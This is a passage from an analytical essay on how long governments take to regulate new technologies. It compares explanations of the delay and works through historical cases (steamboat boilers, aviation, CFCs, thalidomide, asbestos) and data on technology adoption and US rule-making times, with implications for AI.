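Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology, and explain that their argument from slow adoption is about jobs and the economy. On misuse, they rely on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them.

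Besides information, an attacker making a biological weapon needs materials, access to specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. Meeting these other requirements could keep the maturation time long even if AI supplied the information at once. How long depends on how much AI and better equipment also make them easier to meet, which we cannot learn from the spread of electricity or computers.

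Kapoor and Narayanan would add obstacles at these steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. They find cybersecurity encouraging. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders caught up through better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without a general restriction on computers.

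But defences have to spread too. Screening orders works well only if nearly all suppliers do it, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended against AI-assisted cyberattacks. For hazards of this kind, slow adoption can make matters worse because it holds back the defenders more than the attacker.

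Resilience also depends on ordinary policymaking, because governments would have to pass laws, provide money and coordinate many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think the United States does this badly after decades of accumulating veto points and procedures. Restricting the release of AI models would not give policymakers much more time, since they estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced systems.

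## The view that neither clock governs the lag

Two technologies can mature equally fast, in the same country and under the same procedures, and still be regulated after very different delays. In a 1987 study of how American local, state and federal governments make safety policy for dangerous inventions, the political scientist Carl Grafton argued that the delay depends in large part on whether people see the invention as a version of something they already have.

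### Inventions that look familiar

Grafton's account starts when a prototype exists and people know about it. If society treats the invention as similar to an earlier way of doing things, governments settle the initial direction of policy quickly and handle the dangers under existing laws and agencies. If people see it as entirely new, governments tend to do nothing for years or even decades, and the eventual response is likely to be federal. Grafton drew on works about steam boilers, cars, aircraft, nuclear reactors, drugs, aluminium wiring and biotechnology.

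One plausible reason for the pattern is that an agency with authority over boilers can add a new type of boiler to its list. If no agency has authority over an invention, somebody must first persuade a legislature to create that authority. Officials can sometimes avoid that step by stretching an older law, as Italy's privacy regulator did when it used data-protection law against ChatGPT.

The measured lag depends on which kind of old law officials use. If a new engine emits a pollutant that already has a legal limit, the lag is negative because the limit predates the engine. Applying general law, such as negligence, does not end the lag.

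American aviation, with its 23-year lag, fits Grafton's pattern. But aircraft took a long time to become common, so the case could also fit a proportional lag.

*Law Proofing the Future* describes a cycle of marvel, fear and regulation in which novelty makes legislators act. This seems to contradict Grafton, but both could be right, because most of Dickinson's examples are media such as comic books, radio and video games, and the cycle describes what legislators eventually did, not how many years they took.

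According to a 1983 article on the Cato Institute's website, Congress generally sets standards for old products but makes regulators screen new ones, which is stricter treatment. This pattern is harder to reconcile with Grafton. Cars and coal-burning plants have to meet standards, for example, while regulators screen aircraft and new nuclear plants. The Toxic Substances Control Act also requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to screen major new chemicals.

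The screening laws themselves may have come late, as the first federal law on aircraft did. But once such a law exists, it covers a whole class, so a chemical that nobody has made before falls under it immediately. The lag therefore depends on whether the class is familiar, and an unprecedented product can belong to a familiar class.

### Several problems under one name

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) criticises the image of a race between law and technology for treating the progress of both as measurable. She divides the complaints behind this image into four kinds of legal problem.

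| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A new activity needs its own law | Railways endangered their workers and the communities along the line | A statute, often with a new agency |
| Nobody is sure how existing law applies | An Illinois court treated railway lines as public thoroughfares, then a later decision went the other way, and the railway won both cases | A court ruling or a clarifying amendment |
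| An existing rule covers too much or too little | In 2007 American disability law might not have protected workers with a gene for a future illness | An amendment or a separate law, which Congress passed in 2008 |
| The reason for an old rule has disappeared | An invented case: a rule requires a human operator for a machine that no longer needs one | Repeal |

Only a missing law of the first kind clearly counts as a governance lag. Courts can often settle legal uncertainty on their own, as they did in a Tennessee divorce case about frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded custody to the wife. An appeals court then gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court decided that embryos were neither persons nor property, and weighed the former spouses' interests against each other. The dispute ended without a new statute, though controversies over embryos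 continued.

Bennett Moses also retells a story from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who mocked a Vermont justice of the peace for being unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. Most new things need no special law. For example, a car with electric windows is still a vehicle under traffic rules written before electric windows existed.

But lawmakers cannot prepare for everything by drafting carefully. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Afterwards these could be two different women, so a rule giving custody to "the mother" became ambiguous. Bennett Moses uses the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's work on language to argue that unforeseen technology can always create such cases. Some new technologies will therefore always fall outside clear law.

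### Who decides what is new

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme on science, technology and society, rejects the idea that law inevitably lags, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Science, Technology and the Law* (2026). According to the University of Oxford's abstract of her Clarendon lectures, the usual picture, in which facts and inventions come first and norms follow, "profoundly misrepresents" the relationship. She holds that law helps shape science and technology from the start.

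*CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay by Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that American law requires publicly funded discoveries with economic potential to be developed commercially, and that patents determine who profits. Such laws affect how fast a technology matures long before anyone regulates its hazards, so the speed-up factor is partly a product of law.

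Jasanoff accepts that delays occur. The Federation of American Scientists' *Book Review* (2016) reports that her book *The Ethics of Invention* describes ethical deliberation as having fallen behind accelerating innovation. But she disputes that such delays are inevitable. This matters in practice because officials who believe that law always lags have an excuse for doing nothing.

Genetic engineering shows how much choice governments have. The Reagan administration treated the technology as familiar, deciding to regulate its products under existing laws and leave the process itself alone. Jasanoff and her co-authors point out that many American biologists had also regulated themselves to head off legislation. Abroad, where many people found the technology alarmingly new, genetically modified crops provoked boycotts, import restrictions and the destruction of research plots.

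This is a problem for Grafton's explanation. If a government makes a technology familiar by deciding to apply existing law to it, that familiarity cannot also have caused the decision. Lobbying, or a general dislike of regulation, may explain both the decision and the familiarity.

### Known and unknown ways of doing harm

Edward Parson, an environmental law professor, focuses on how a technology does harm rather than on the invention itself. In his account, controlling a risk takes enough knowledge to see what should be done and enough legal, political and technical capacity to do it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) argues that a new technology need not be hard to understand in the respects that matter for safety. A radically new factory still uses energy and emits substances whose effects scientists may already know. Most major successes in environmental, health and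 safety regulation over the preceding 40 years were of this kind.

Such knowledge makes control easier to achieve, but not prompt. Parson observes that millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up. Advocates of regulation often lose to industry the first time or two, but they tend to win later, as pollution grows and engineers show that controls are affordable. His account therefore supports the weaker claim that familiar dangers eventually get adequate treatment more than it supports Grafton's claim that they get quick treatment.

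Delay is worse when scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use. In the 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust. In the 1970s Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found that chlorofluorocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals, could destroy the ozone layer. Parson expects new mechanisms of harm to predict difficulty and delay better than new technologies do. Scientists first disagree sincerely about the evidence, and then the threatened companies have a reason to prolong the disagreement.

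Most of these issues reached the policy agenda soon after scientists described the mechanism. This suggests that much of the governance lag was time spent waiting for the science, which faster research could shorten. Unless the harm itself took decades to appear, an AI that sped up toxicology as much as chemistry might reveal a new compound's dangers correspondingly sooner. The lag would then depend on the pace of technology, through its effect on how quickly people learn about harm.

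Parson treats climate change as the exception. Scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and they confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before the issue reached the policy agenda. He blames economic and ideological interests for most of the later controversy.

Control can also be good where knowledge is poor. Nobody can calculate the risk of a reactor accident precisely, but there are few reactors, competent organisations run them, and people dread an accident so much that strict safety measures face little political opposition. Governments can control dangerous research by attaching conditions to public money or suspending funding.

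Parson's cases are weaker evidence about how long governance lagged than about how well technologies were controlled. He counts civil aviation as a success because flying became very safe, regardless of how late the first American safety law came. He also sorted the cases after seeing how they turned out, and he describes the resulting types as illustrations rather than a strict classification.

### Nanotechnology

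Nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, looks like a good example of an unfamiliar technology without a rule. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant recalls discussions he joined 15 years earlier, in which some people insisted that only binding law would be enough. He reports that the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote.

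That is true of statutes but too strong for regulations. Congress does not appear to have passed a statute dedicated to the hazards of nanomaterials since Marchant wrote. But in 2017 the EPA adopted a binding rule specific to nanomaterials under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which required companies to report information about chemicals they produce at the nanoscale. The rule did not restrict the use of these chemicals, so whether the lag ended in 2017 depends on whether a reporting duty counts as a rule aimed at the hazard.

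The case also leaves the role of familiarity unclear. A follower of Grafton could say that Congress did nothing because nanotechnology seemed new. Someone else could say that Congress had no need to act because the EPA saw nanomaterials as chemicals, which made them familiar. Both explanations fit the lack of a statute, so we can't use it to choose between them. Some of the delay may have been sensible, since Marchant himself thought in 2011 that regulation would be premature.

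Parson would question whether nanotechnology is a single case. He lists it, along with AI and synthetic biology, among technologies whose single name covers very different activities and risks. Nanotechnology has no obvious date of first demonstration and no single maturation time. A researcher could measure the lag much better for one hazard, such as workers inhaling carbon nanotubes.

### Scoring familiarity in advance

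To avoid circular explanations, researchers would have to score familiarity using only what people knew at the time of the first demonstration. They could give a panel of lawyers the statutes then in force and a description of the invention that omits its name and later history. Each lawyer would say whether a binding rule already covered the hazard, and if so, which rule and which agency. The familiarity score would be the share who chose the same rule. This follows one of Bennett Moses's definitions of legal uncertainty, the absence of near-consensus among lawyers about the consequences of known conduct.

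A separate score would record whether reference works of the period described the mechanism of harm. For car exhaust in 1940, the score for the vehicle would be high and the score for the smog would be low. If the two scores were merged, researchers could not tell whether Grafton's explanation or Parson's fitted better.

Lawyers would probably recognise an aeroplane under any description, so the panel would work best for obscure inventions. For famous ones, researchers could use early newspaper reports or check whether the patent office put the invention in an existing class. They should prefer documents from before the lobbying began, because a company may call its product ordinary to stay under a mild law, or revolutionary to escape a strict one.

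The analysis would then need two steps, because the formula for the elasticity b cannot handle negative lags. Researchers would first estimate how familiarity affects the chance that a rule already applied when a technology was first demonstrated. For technologies without such a rule, they would estimate how the lag varies with maturation time and familiarity.

Leaving familiarity out could badly distort b, which was 0.32 in the earlier example of two technologies. If the faster technology was also the more familiar, familiarity could account for the whole difference, and b could be 0. If it was the less familiar, b could be well above 0.32.

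### What faster discovery would change

If familiarity alone set the lag, making a technology mature faster would not change its lag. Lags would differ greatly between technologies, but b would be 0 for each. For hazards that no rule covers, this possibility is as worrying as a fixed lag.

Suppose four new hazards appear each year and existing rules cover three of them. The fourth takes 20 years to mature and 25 years to get a rule, leaving an exposure gap of 5 years in which it is usable but unregulated. On average, 5 hazards are then in this gap. If discovery and maturation both become five times faster but rules still take 25 years, five uncovered hazards appear each year, each matures in 4 years, and each gap lasts 21 years. The number of hazards in the gap eventually rises to 105. If the share of new hazards that no existing rule covers also fell from 25% to 5%, the number would still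 rise to 21.

The share of hazards that fit no existing law therefore matters a great deal, but speed still has an effect. Parson expects more of the difficult kinds of risk, because human activity is disturbing natural processes that scientists have not fully explored, and because fields such as synthetic biology create capabilities with many possible uses. However, faster discovery might mostly produce variants of known things, and a rule made for the first member of a new class can cover later ones.

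Understanding how a hazard works is not enough to make it safe either. Doctors understand how infections spread, so an engineered pathogen might not involve the kind of scientific surprise that delayed action on smog, but control would still be difficult. Parson noted that basic gene-editing kits were starting to sell for about $200, and that enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to design microbes at home, where governments could not rely on the conditions they attach to research grants.

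## Whether rules follow invention, commercial spread or visible harm

If a rule arrives 15 years after an invention, legislators may have worked on it throughout, or they may have started only after an accident in the tenth year. The lag is the same in both cases, but the forecasts differ. If governments respond to accidents, a technology that matures faster gets its rule sooner, even though legislators work no faster than before.

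Suppose an invention goes on regular sale in year 6, first causes serious harm in year 10 and gets a rule in year 15. If the technology developed, sold and caused accidents five times faster, but governments responded as slowly as before, the date of the rule would depend on whether they were responding to the invention, its sale or the harm.

| Event that governments respond to | Response time | Governance lag, before and after | Exposure gap, before and after |
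|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 15 years | 15 → 15 years | 5 → 13 years |
| First regular sale | 9 years | 15 → 10.2 years | 5 → 8.2 years |
| First serious harm | 5 years | 15 → 7 years | 5 → 5 years |

In the bottom row, the lag more than halves even though officials work no faster. The formula L = F + V / s applies again, with V now the wait for the first serious harm and F the time governments take to respond to it. But the exposure gap stays at five years, and a technology that spreads five times faster will have many more users during those years, so a shorter lag can come with more damage.

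### Steamboats

John Fitch demonstrated a steamboat on the Delaware River in 1787 and ran a scheduled service in 1790, but it lost money. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. On 9 June 1816, a boiler burst on the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio, in the first deadly explosion on an American steamboat. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, 22 years after that explosion.

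*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the early debates in Congress as reactions to spectacular explosions. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers soon reached the House of Representatives but did not pass. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60. The House asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to experiment on boilers. A safety bill failed in 1832. The Senate passed another in January 1838, but the House did nothing until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April and killed about 150 people. The bill became law on 7 July, 73 days after the explosion, as the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.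 It required steamboat owners to take out new licences by 1 October and have their boilers inspected every six months.

The timing of boiler regulation depended on more than the number of deaths. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists other obstacles: owners opposed regulation, experts disagreed about why boilers exploded, and many politicians doubted that the Constitution allowed Congress to interfere with private property. The Franklin Institute took almost seven years to finish its tests on the explosions, which showed, among other things, that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

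Legislators might respond to the number of deaths or to the risk of each journey, and figures in Langlois and colleagues show that the two moved in opposite directions on the western rivers. Explosions killed about 18 people a year in 1825–29 and about 160 a year in 1847–51, but traffic grew so much that deaths per mile travelled roughly halved. Congress acted in 1838 and again in 1852, which fits a response to the number of deaths better than a response to risk. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought that the shock of individual disasters moved legislators more than any calculation of relative risk.

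The 1838 act was weak. It set no standard for boilers, and owners paid the inspectors five dollars a visit. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect on explosions. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. The law passed in August 1852 created a federal inspection service and required annual pressure tests. In 1853, explosions per mile were about a quarter of what the earlier trend would have predicted. The lag from the first deadly explosion was therefore 22 years to a binding rule and 36 years to an effective one.

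Some states had acted earlier. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and New York and Louisiana had passed laws long before 1838, according to a report printed by the U.S. Congress. But these laws applied only to travel within each state, and Invention & Technology calls them virtually ineffective.

British politicians responded to the same hazard much sooner. In April 1817 a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich and killed eleven people. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the House of Commons was debating a motion for a committee on such explosions by 8 May. It also records that on 7 July one member said he would move for a bill to register every steamboat and stop any without an engineer's certificate from carrying passengers. The US House of Representatives first discussed the subject in 1824, eight years after the *Washington* exploded. The two countries used much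 the same machines, so the difference probably lay in politics and geography. Most early American explosions happened on distant rivers, while the *Aetna* blew up in the country's largest port.

### Aviation

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. In September 1908, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge became the first person to die in an aeroplane crash, as Orville Wright's passenger in a demonstration for the US Army. The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane opened in Florida in January 1914 and closed after about four months. *The Road to Regulation* (Neal, 2002) describes American flying as free of federal control until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which created the first federal agency with authority over the licensing, inspection and operation of aircraft.

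The aviation industry had asked for this law. Its leaders believed aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential unless the federal government set and maintained safety standards. It was hard for airlines to win the public's trust while stunt pilots kept crashing at fairs. Opponents distrusted federal interference or wanted to leave regulation to the states.

The law came eight months after President Coolidge took up the matter. He appointed his board in September 1925, days after the navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm and Colonel Billy Mitchell publicly accused the army and navy of mismanaging aviation. The board reported around the beginning of December, and Coolidge signed the act on 20 May 1926. The board dealt mainly with military aviation, so a run of civilian crashes does not explain the timing well. Commercial growth explains it better. Private companies had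 begun carrying airmail under government contract in February 1926, so the act came almost as soon as commercial flying became a lasting business in the United States.

Events in Europe fit the same explanation. Daily flights between London and Paris began in August 1919. In October, governments signed the Paris Convention, which required aircraft on international flights to have certificates of airworthiness and their crews to have licences. The treaty entered into force in July 1922, although the United States never ratified it. Lasting commercial flights thus began more than six years earlier in Europe than in the United States, and the treaty took effect nearly four years before the American act.

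An earlier law, Britain's Aerial Navigation Act of 1911, does not fit this pattern. Parliament passed it eight years after the first flight and before any airline flew aeroplanes. It allowed the government to ban flying over particular areas to protect the public. It was much narrower than the later laws, but it was a binding safety law.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for General Motors in 1928 and announced them in 1930. Factory production began around 1931. The main selling point of CFCs was safety, because they replaced refrigerants that could burn or poison people. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, recall the warning that aerosol sprays might cause millions of cases of skin cancer.

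From late 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans, four years after scientists warned that the chemicals could deplete the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole in the layer over Antarctica seven years after the ban, so the first American rule came before anyone had observed the damage. It was also fairly cheap to obey, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants. The ban did not cover refrigerators and air conditioners, which had no such ready substitute. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production for all uses, in September 1987. It entered into force in January 1989, 15 years after the warning.

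Commercial spread explains little here, since CFCs were on sale for more than 40 years before the first rule. Faster sales in the 1930s would not necessarily have brought the warning forward, because Molina and Rowland built on measurements of CFCs in the air by the British scientist James Lovelock, who used a detector he invented only in 1957.

### Thalidomide and asbestos

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal developed thalidomide in 1954 and sold it as a sedative from October 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to severe limb deformities in newborns, and the company withdrew it within two weeks. The United States passed a stricter drug law in October 1962.

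The one-year American lag was not simply a prompt response to visible harm. The FDA had never approved thalidomide. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept asking the American distributor for better evidence of safety, using powers that Congress had granted in 1938. If that older law counts as the first binding rule, the American lag was negative. Work on the 1962 law also began before the scandal. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, at first mainly because of its prices, and his bill was already before Congress. Countries where the drug had been on general sale took longer. Britain passed its Medicines Act in 1968, and West Germany's law requiring proof of safety and effectiveness took effect in 1978.

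Asbestos has no date of invention, because people have used it since antiquity. Factories began using it on a large scale in the late 1870s. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. The government commissioned a proper study three decades later, and in 1930 its doctors reported lung scarring in about a quarter of the workers they examined. Regulations to control dust in asbestos factories took effect in 1932. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in the 1980s and white asbestos in 1999.

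Biology explains part of the contrast between the two cases. Thalidomide caused an unusual deformity that anyone could see at birth, within months of exposure. Asbestos diseases take decades to develop and can look like other lung diseases. Morone and Woodhouse write that persuasive evidence of harm took about 25 years to accumulate for the insecticide DDT, and longer for lead and asbestos. Faster adoption of asbestos would not have shortened that delay.

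### The lags compared

The table measures each lag to the first national rule, in whole calendar years. The year in brackets is the starting date.

| Case | First binding rule | Lag from invention | Lag from regular commercial use | Lag from first recognised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1838 | 51 years (1787) | 31 years (1807) | 22 years (1816) |
| Aviation, US | 1926 | 23 years (1903) | 12 years (1914) | 18 years (1908) |
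| CFCs, US | 1978 | 50 years (1928) | 47 years (1931) | 4 years (1974) |
| Thalidomide, US law | 1962 | 8 years (1954) | 5 years (1957, West Germany) | 1 year (1961) |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1932 | no date | 53 years (about 1879) | 34 years (1898) |
| Longest minus shortest | | 43 years | 48 years | 33 years |
| Longest divided by shortest | | 6 | 11 | 34 |

The lag is not steady, whether measured from invention, commercial spread or recognised harm. In years, the lag from recognised harm varies least, with a standard deviation of about 14 years against 21 for the other two. But it is also the shortest on average, and short lags have less room to differ. Relative to its average, the lag from recognised harm varies most and the lag from invention varies least. Leaving out asbestos, which has no lag from invention, does not change this order.

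The choice of rule affects the measured lag as much as the choice of starting date does. The lags below again start from the first recognised harm, but run to the earliest and latest rules that could reasonably count.

| Case | Earliest rule | Lag | Latest rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Alabama's inspection law, 1826 | 10 years | Second federal act, 1852 | 36 years |
| Aviation | Britain's Aerial Navigation Act, 1911 | 3 years | US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 18 years |
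| CFCs | Oregon's ban on CFC aerosols, 1977 | 3 years | Montreal Protocol in force, 1989 | 15 years |
| Thalidomide | US drug law of 1938 | −23 years | West German drug law, 1978 | 17 years |
| Asbestos | British factory regulations, 1932 | 34 years | British ban on white asbestos, 1999 | 101 years |

With the latest rules, four of the five lags fall between 15 and 36 years, which looks much steadier than before. By choosing which rules to count, someone could argue either that governments take about 20 years to respond to harm or that they respond within three years.

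Five chosen cases can't provide a useful estimate of the elasticity b either. With the years from invention to first recognised harm as a rough stand-in for the maturation time, the four cases with an invention date give a b of about 0.64. Without thalidomide it falls to 0.38, which is closer to a fixed lag, and without aviation it rises to 1.05, which is slightly more than proportional. Even the 0.64 is partly an artefact, because the wait for harm is a large part of the lag from invention, so the two will tend to rise together whatever governments do.

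The sample is also biased towards harm as the explanation, because people remember these technologies for killing or injuring many people and for eventually being regulated. It omits rules that came before any such disaster, such as the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect ten years after Sputnik, and the conditions the United States placed on funding for recombinant DNA research in 1976.

### Disasters as starting dates

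Many histories measure the lag from a disaster. Congress passed the 1838 act 73 days after the *Moselle* exploded, which would make it one of the fastest regulators on record. But the *Aetna* and the *Helen McGregor* had exploded earlier without producing a safety law. Measuring from the last disaster before a law will nearly always give a short lag, because historians choose that disaster partly because a law followed it.

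The disasters that led to laws also came when Congress was already considering a bill. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill before the *Moselle* exploded, and Kefauver's drug bill was before Congress when Americans learned about thalidomide. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress passed a drug bill that it had been considering for several years. By contrast, when the *Aetna* exploded in 1824, House members had little time left in the session and almost no information about boilers.

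This suggests that a disaster more often helps pass a law already in preparation than prompts a new one. If so, faster technology would shorten only part of the wait. Accidents would come sooner, but drafting a bill, settling a scientific dispute and finding allies would still take time, and an accident that came before this work was done might not lead to a law. Preparation would then be worth more as technology sped up. The evidence for this is a handful of American laws, though, and a bill that is pending when disaster strikes may have been close to passing anyway.

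Electricity shows how much the place of an accident can matter. *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022) describes how a lineman in New York died in a tangle of overhead wires above a lunchtime crowd that included influential city politicians. Similar deaths in less public places had attracted less attention. Clarke and Cooke, who stress that they are not historians, credit such accidents with some of the first government rules on electricity, which required companies to bury high-voltage wires. However, New York State had already ordered its largest cities to put their wires underground in 1884, five years before the lineman's death, and companies had resisted. The accident therefore seems to have sped up enforcement more than lawmaking. Clarke and Cooke add that Britain had no comparable series of accidents, yet in 1882 its parliament asked an engineers' society to write fire-safety rules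 for electric lighting.

Accidents can also lead to poor rules. Thomas Edison used the deaths in New York to argue for a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold. He also opposed burying the wires. A legislature that followed his advice would have adopted a poor rule after only a short lag.

### Has the lag shortened as adoption sped up?

A larger body of data allows an indirect test. If governments respond to commercial spread, and new technologies now spread sooner after invention than they did in the nineteenth century, rules should also come sooner.

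Newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention than older ones did. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average lag was 47 years. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

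In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo repeated the exercise with 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average adoption lag of 41 years. Worldwide, the lag was about 1.1% shorter for each later year of invention. In advanced economies, which wrote most of the early safety rules, it was only 0.68% shorter. At that rate, an invention made a century later reaches these countries in about half the time.

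Both studies infer when a country first used a technology from the shape of the growth curve, since use typically grows fastest just after a technology arrives and then slows. This method often fails. Comin and Hobijn discarded almost a third of their estimates because they implied that a country adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention, and only 57% of Fink and colleagues' estimates passed their tests. Right-censoring also exaggerates the trend toward shorter lags. Fourth-generation mobile networks (4G) began in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag above 14 years, whereas some lags for steamships reach 180 years.

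The recent acceleration may be narrower than it looks. Fink and colleagues report that adoption lags fell by almost 6% a year for technologies invented after 1990, but the only such technologies in their data are three generations of mobile network. The abstract gives an adoption lag of 15 years for the period after 2000, while the paper's table shows 7 years for 3G and 2 for 4G. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37. These figures depend on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people drove electric cars in the 1890s. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* partly attributes AI's fast adoption to existing digital infrastructure, an advantage that a new kind of reactor or factory would lack. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also finds a much weaker trend when it measures incomes instead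 of machines. The number of years needed to catch up with American income has fallen only from the high 60s to the low 60s.

The test lacks a matching series of governance lags. Brookings' *A blueprint for technology governance in the post-pandemic world* presents the fall in adoption lags as part of the pacing problem, and contrasts the weeks it can take to introduce a product with the years it takes to change a law. It also cites a finding by Deloitte that American regulators had never edited 67% of the sections in the Code of Federal Regulations, but that figure concerns updates to existing rules rather than the time it takes to introduce a first rule.

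The dated cases allow only a crude version of the test. If governance lags had shrunk from the steamboat's 51 years at the same rate as adoption lags in advanced economies, the lag would have been 23 years for aviation, 20 for CFCs and 16 for thalidomide. The actual lags were 23, 50 and 8 years. The exact match for aviation could easily be luck, because the year of invention explains only about a fifth of the variation in adoption lags in these countries. The CFC lag does not support a fixed lag, even though it is almost as long as the steamboat's, because legislators had no reason to act for the first 46 of those 50 years.

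A better sample would still cover only modest changes in speed. At 0.68% a year, the speed-up over the 167 years from Fitch's steamboat to the invention of thalidomide is about threefold. Legislatures, courts and the press changed a great deal over that period too, so shorter lags could have come from better institutions as easily as from faster technology.

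## How long rule-making takes and whether that time has changed

Agencies and parliaments publish the dates on which they propose and adopt rules, so researchers can measure part of the response lag directly. If the fixed-lag view is right, the time between proposal and adoption should have changed little over the decades. The records cover thousands of rules, but few of them concern new technologies. Most deal with matters such as scaffolding, hunting or health insurance, and many only update an older rule. The records can therefore show how fast institutions work, but not whether the same institutions would work faster on a technology that matured sooner.

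### Notice and comment

Congress leaves much of the detail of American law to federal agencies, whose rules are as binding as statutes. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and then publishes a final rule, a process called notice-and-comment rule-making. The comment period generally lasts 30 to 90 days, according to *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015), and the agency must respond to substantive comments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes two reviews by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), one before the proposal is published and one before the final rule is. Once the rule is final, opponents can ask a court to strike it down.

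Marchant's claim that institutions are slowing down relied partly on the "ossification" of rule-making, the process by which it became slower and more difficult. Many legal scholars say this started in the 1970s, when courts, presidents and Congress began to demand more analysis from agencies. Much of their evidence came from individual rules that had taken notoriously long.

### Forty years of rules from one department

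Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), collected a much larger sample: 2,718 final rules, on subjects from endangered species to mining. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for every proposal on which the Department of the Interior invited comments between 1950 and 1990, and matched each to its final rule. They chose the department because its main agencies existed throughout the period, whereas the EPA, for example, dates only from 1970.

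| Department of the Interior | Proposed 1950–75 | Proposed 1976–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules final within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Rules final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Time until 90% of rules were final | about 1 year | about 2 years |
| Proposals that ever became final rules | 89% | 88% |

Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for ossification is fairly weak. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and still finished most of them within a year. Only 17 of the 2,718 rules took five years or more. The public also benefited from the extra time, because the National Park Service now had to answer comments. This is partly why the agency's average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014. In one rule from 1959, it had said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented".

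But the time needed to finish 90% of the rules doubled, so these figures don't support the idea that rule-making takes a constant time. Yackee and Yackee accept that it became slower in this sense. Some of the slowdown came from rules on new subjects. After Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished slightly less than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with nearly all its other rules.

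An earlier study by Yackee and Yackee covered all federal agencies from 1983 to 2006. Law professor Cary Coglianese, who reviewed the study in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness*, gives the sample as 14,495 rules and the first year as 1988. Most rules took well under two years from proposal to final rule. Rules that went through OMB review generally finished sooner than comparable rules that did not. Review delayed only the minority of rules that had already taken much longer than usual. Yackee and Yackee suspect that agencies pay more attention to rules that OMB will review. If so, an extra procedural step doesn't always mean a longer wait.

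Yackee and Yackee (2025) have since found a similar pattern in state governments. For *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, they surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states, whose answers suggest that state agencies issue many rules and do so quickly. This is weaker evidence about durations than the federal records because it relies on officials' reports about their own agencies.

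### The years before a proposal

Richard Pierce, a law professor who has long argued that ossification is real, objected that the Interior study starts measuring too late in the process. Courts reject a final rule that departs too far from the proposal, so an agency has to do most of its work before it proposes anything. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012) cites a study of 90 EPA rules that averaged four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. Pierce applies the same ratio to the Department of the Interior and estimates that most of its rules took up to six to eight years in all.

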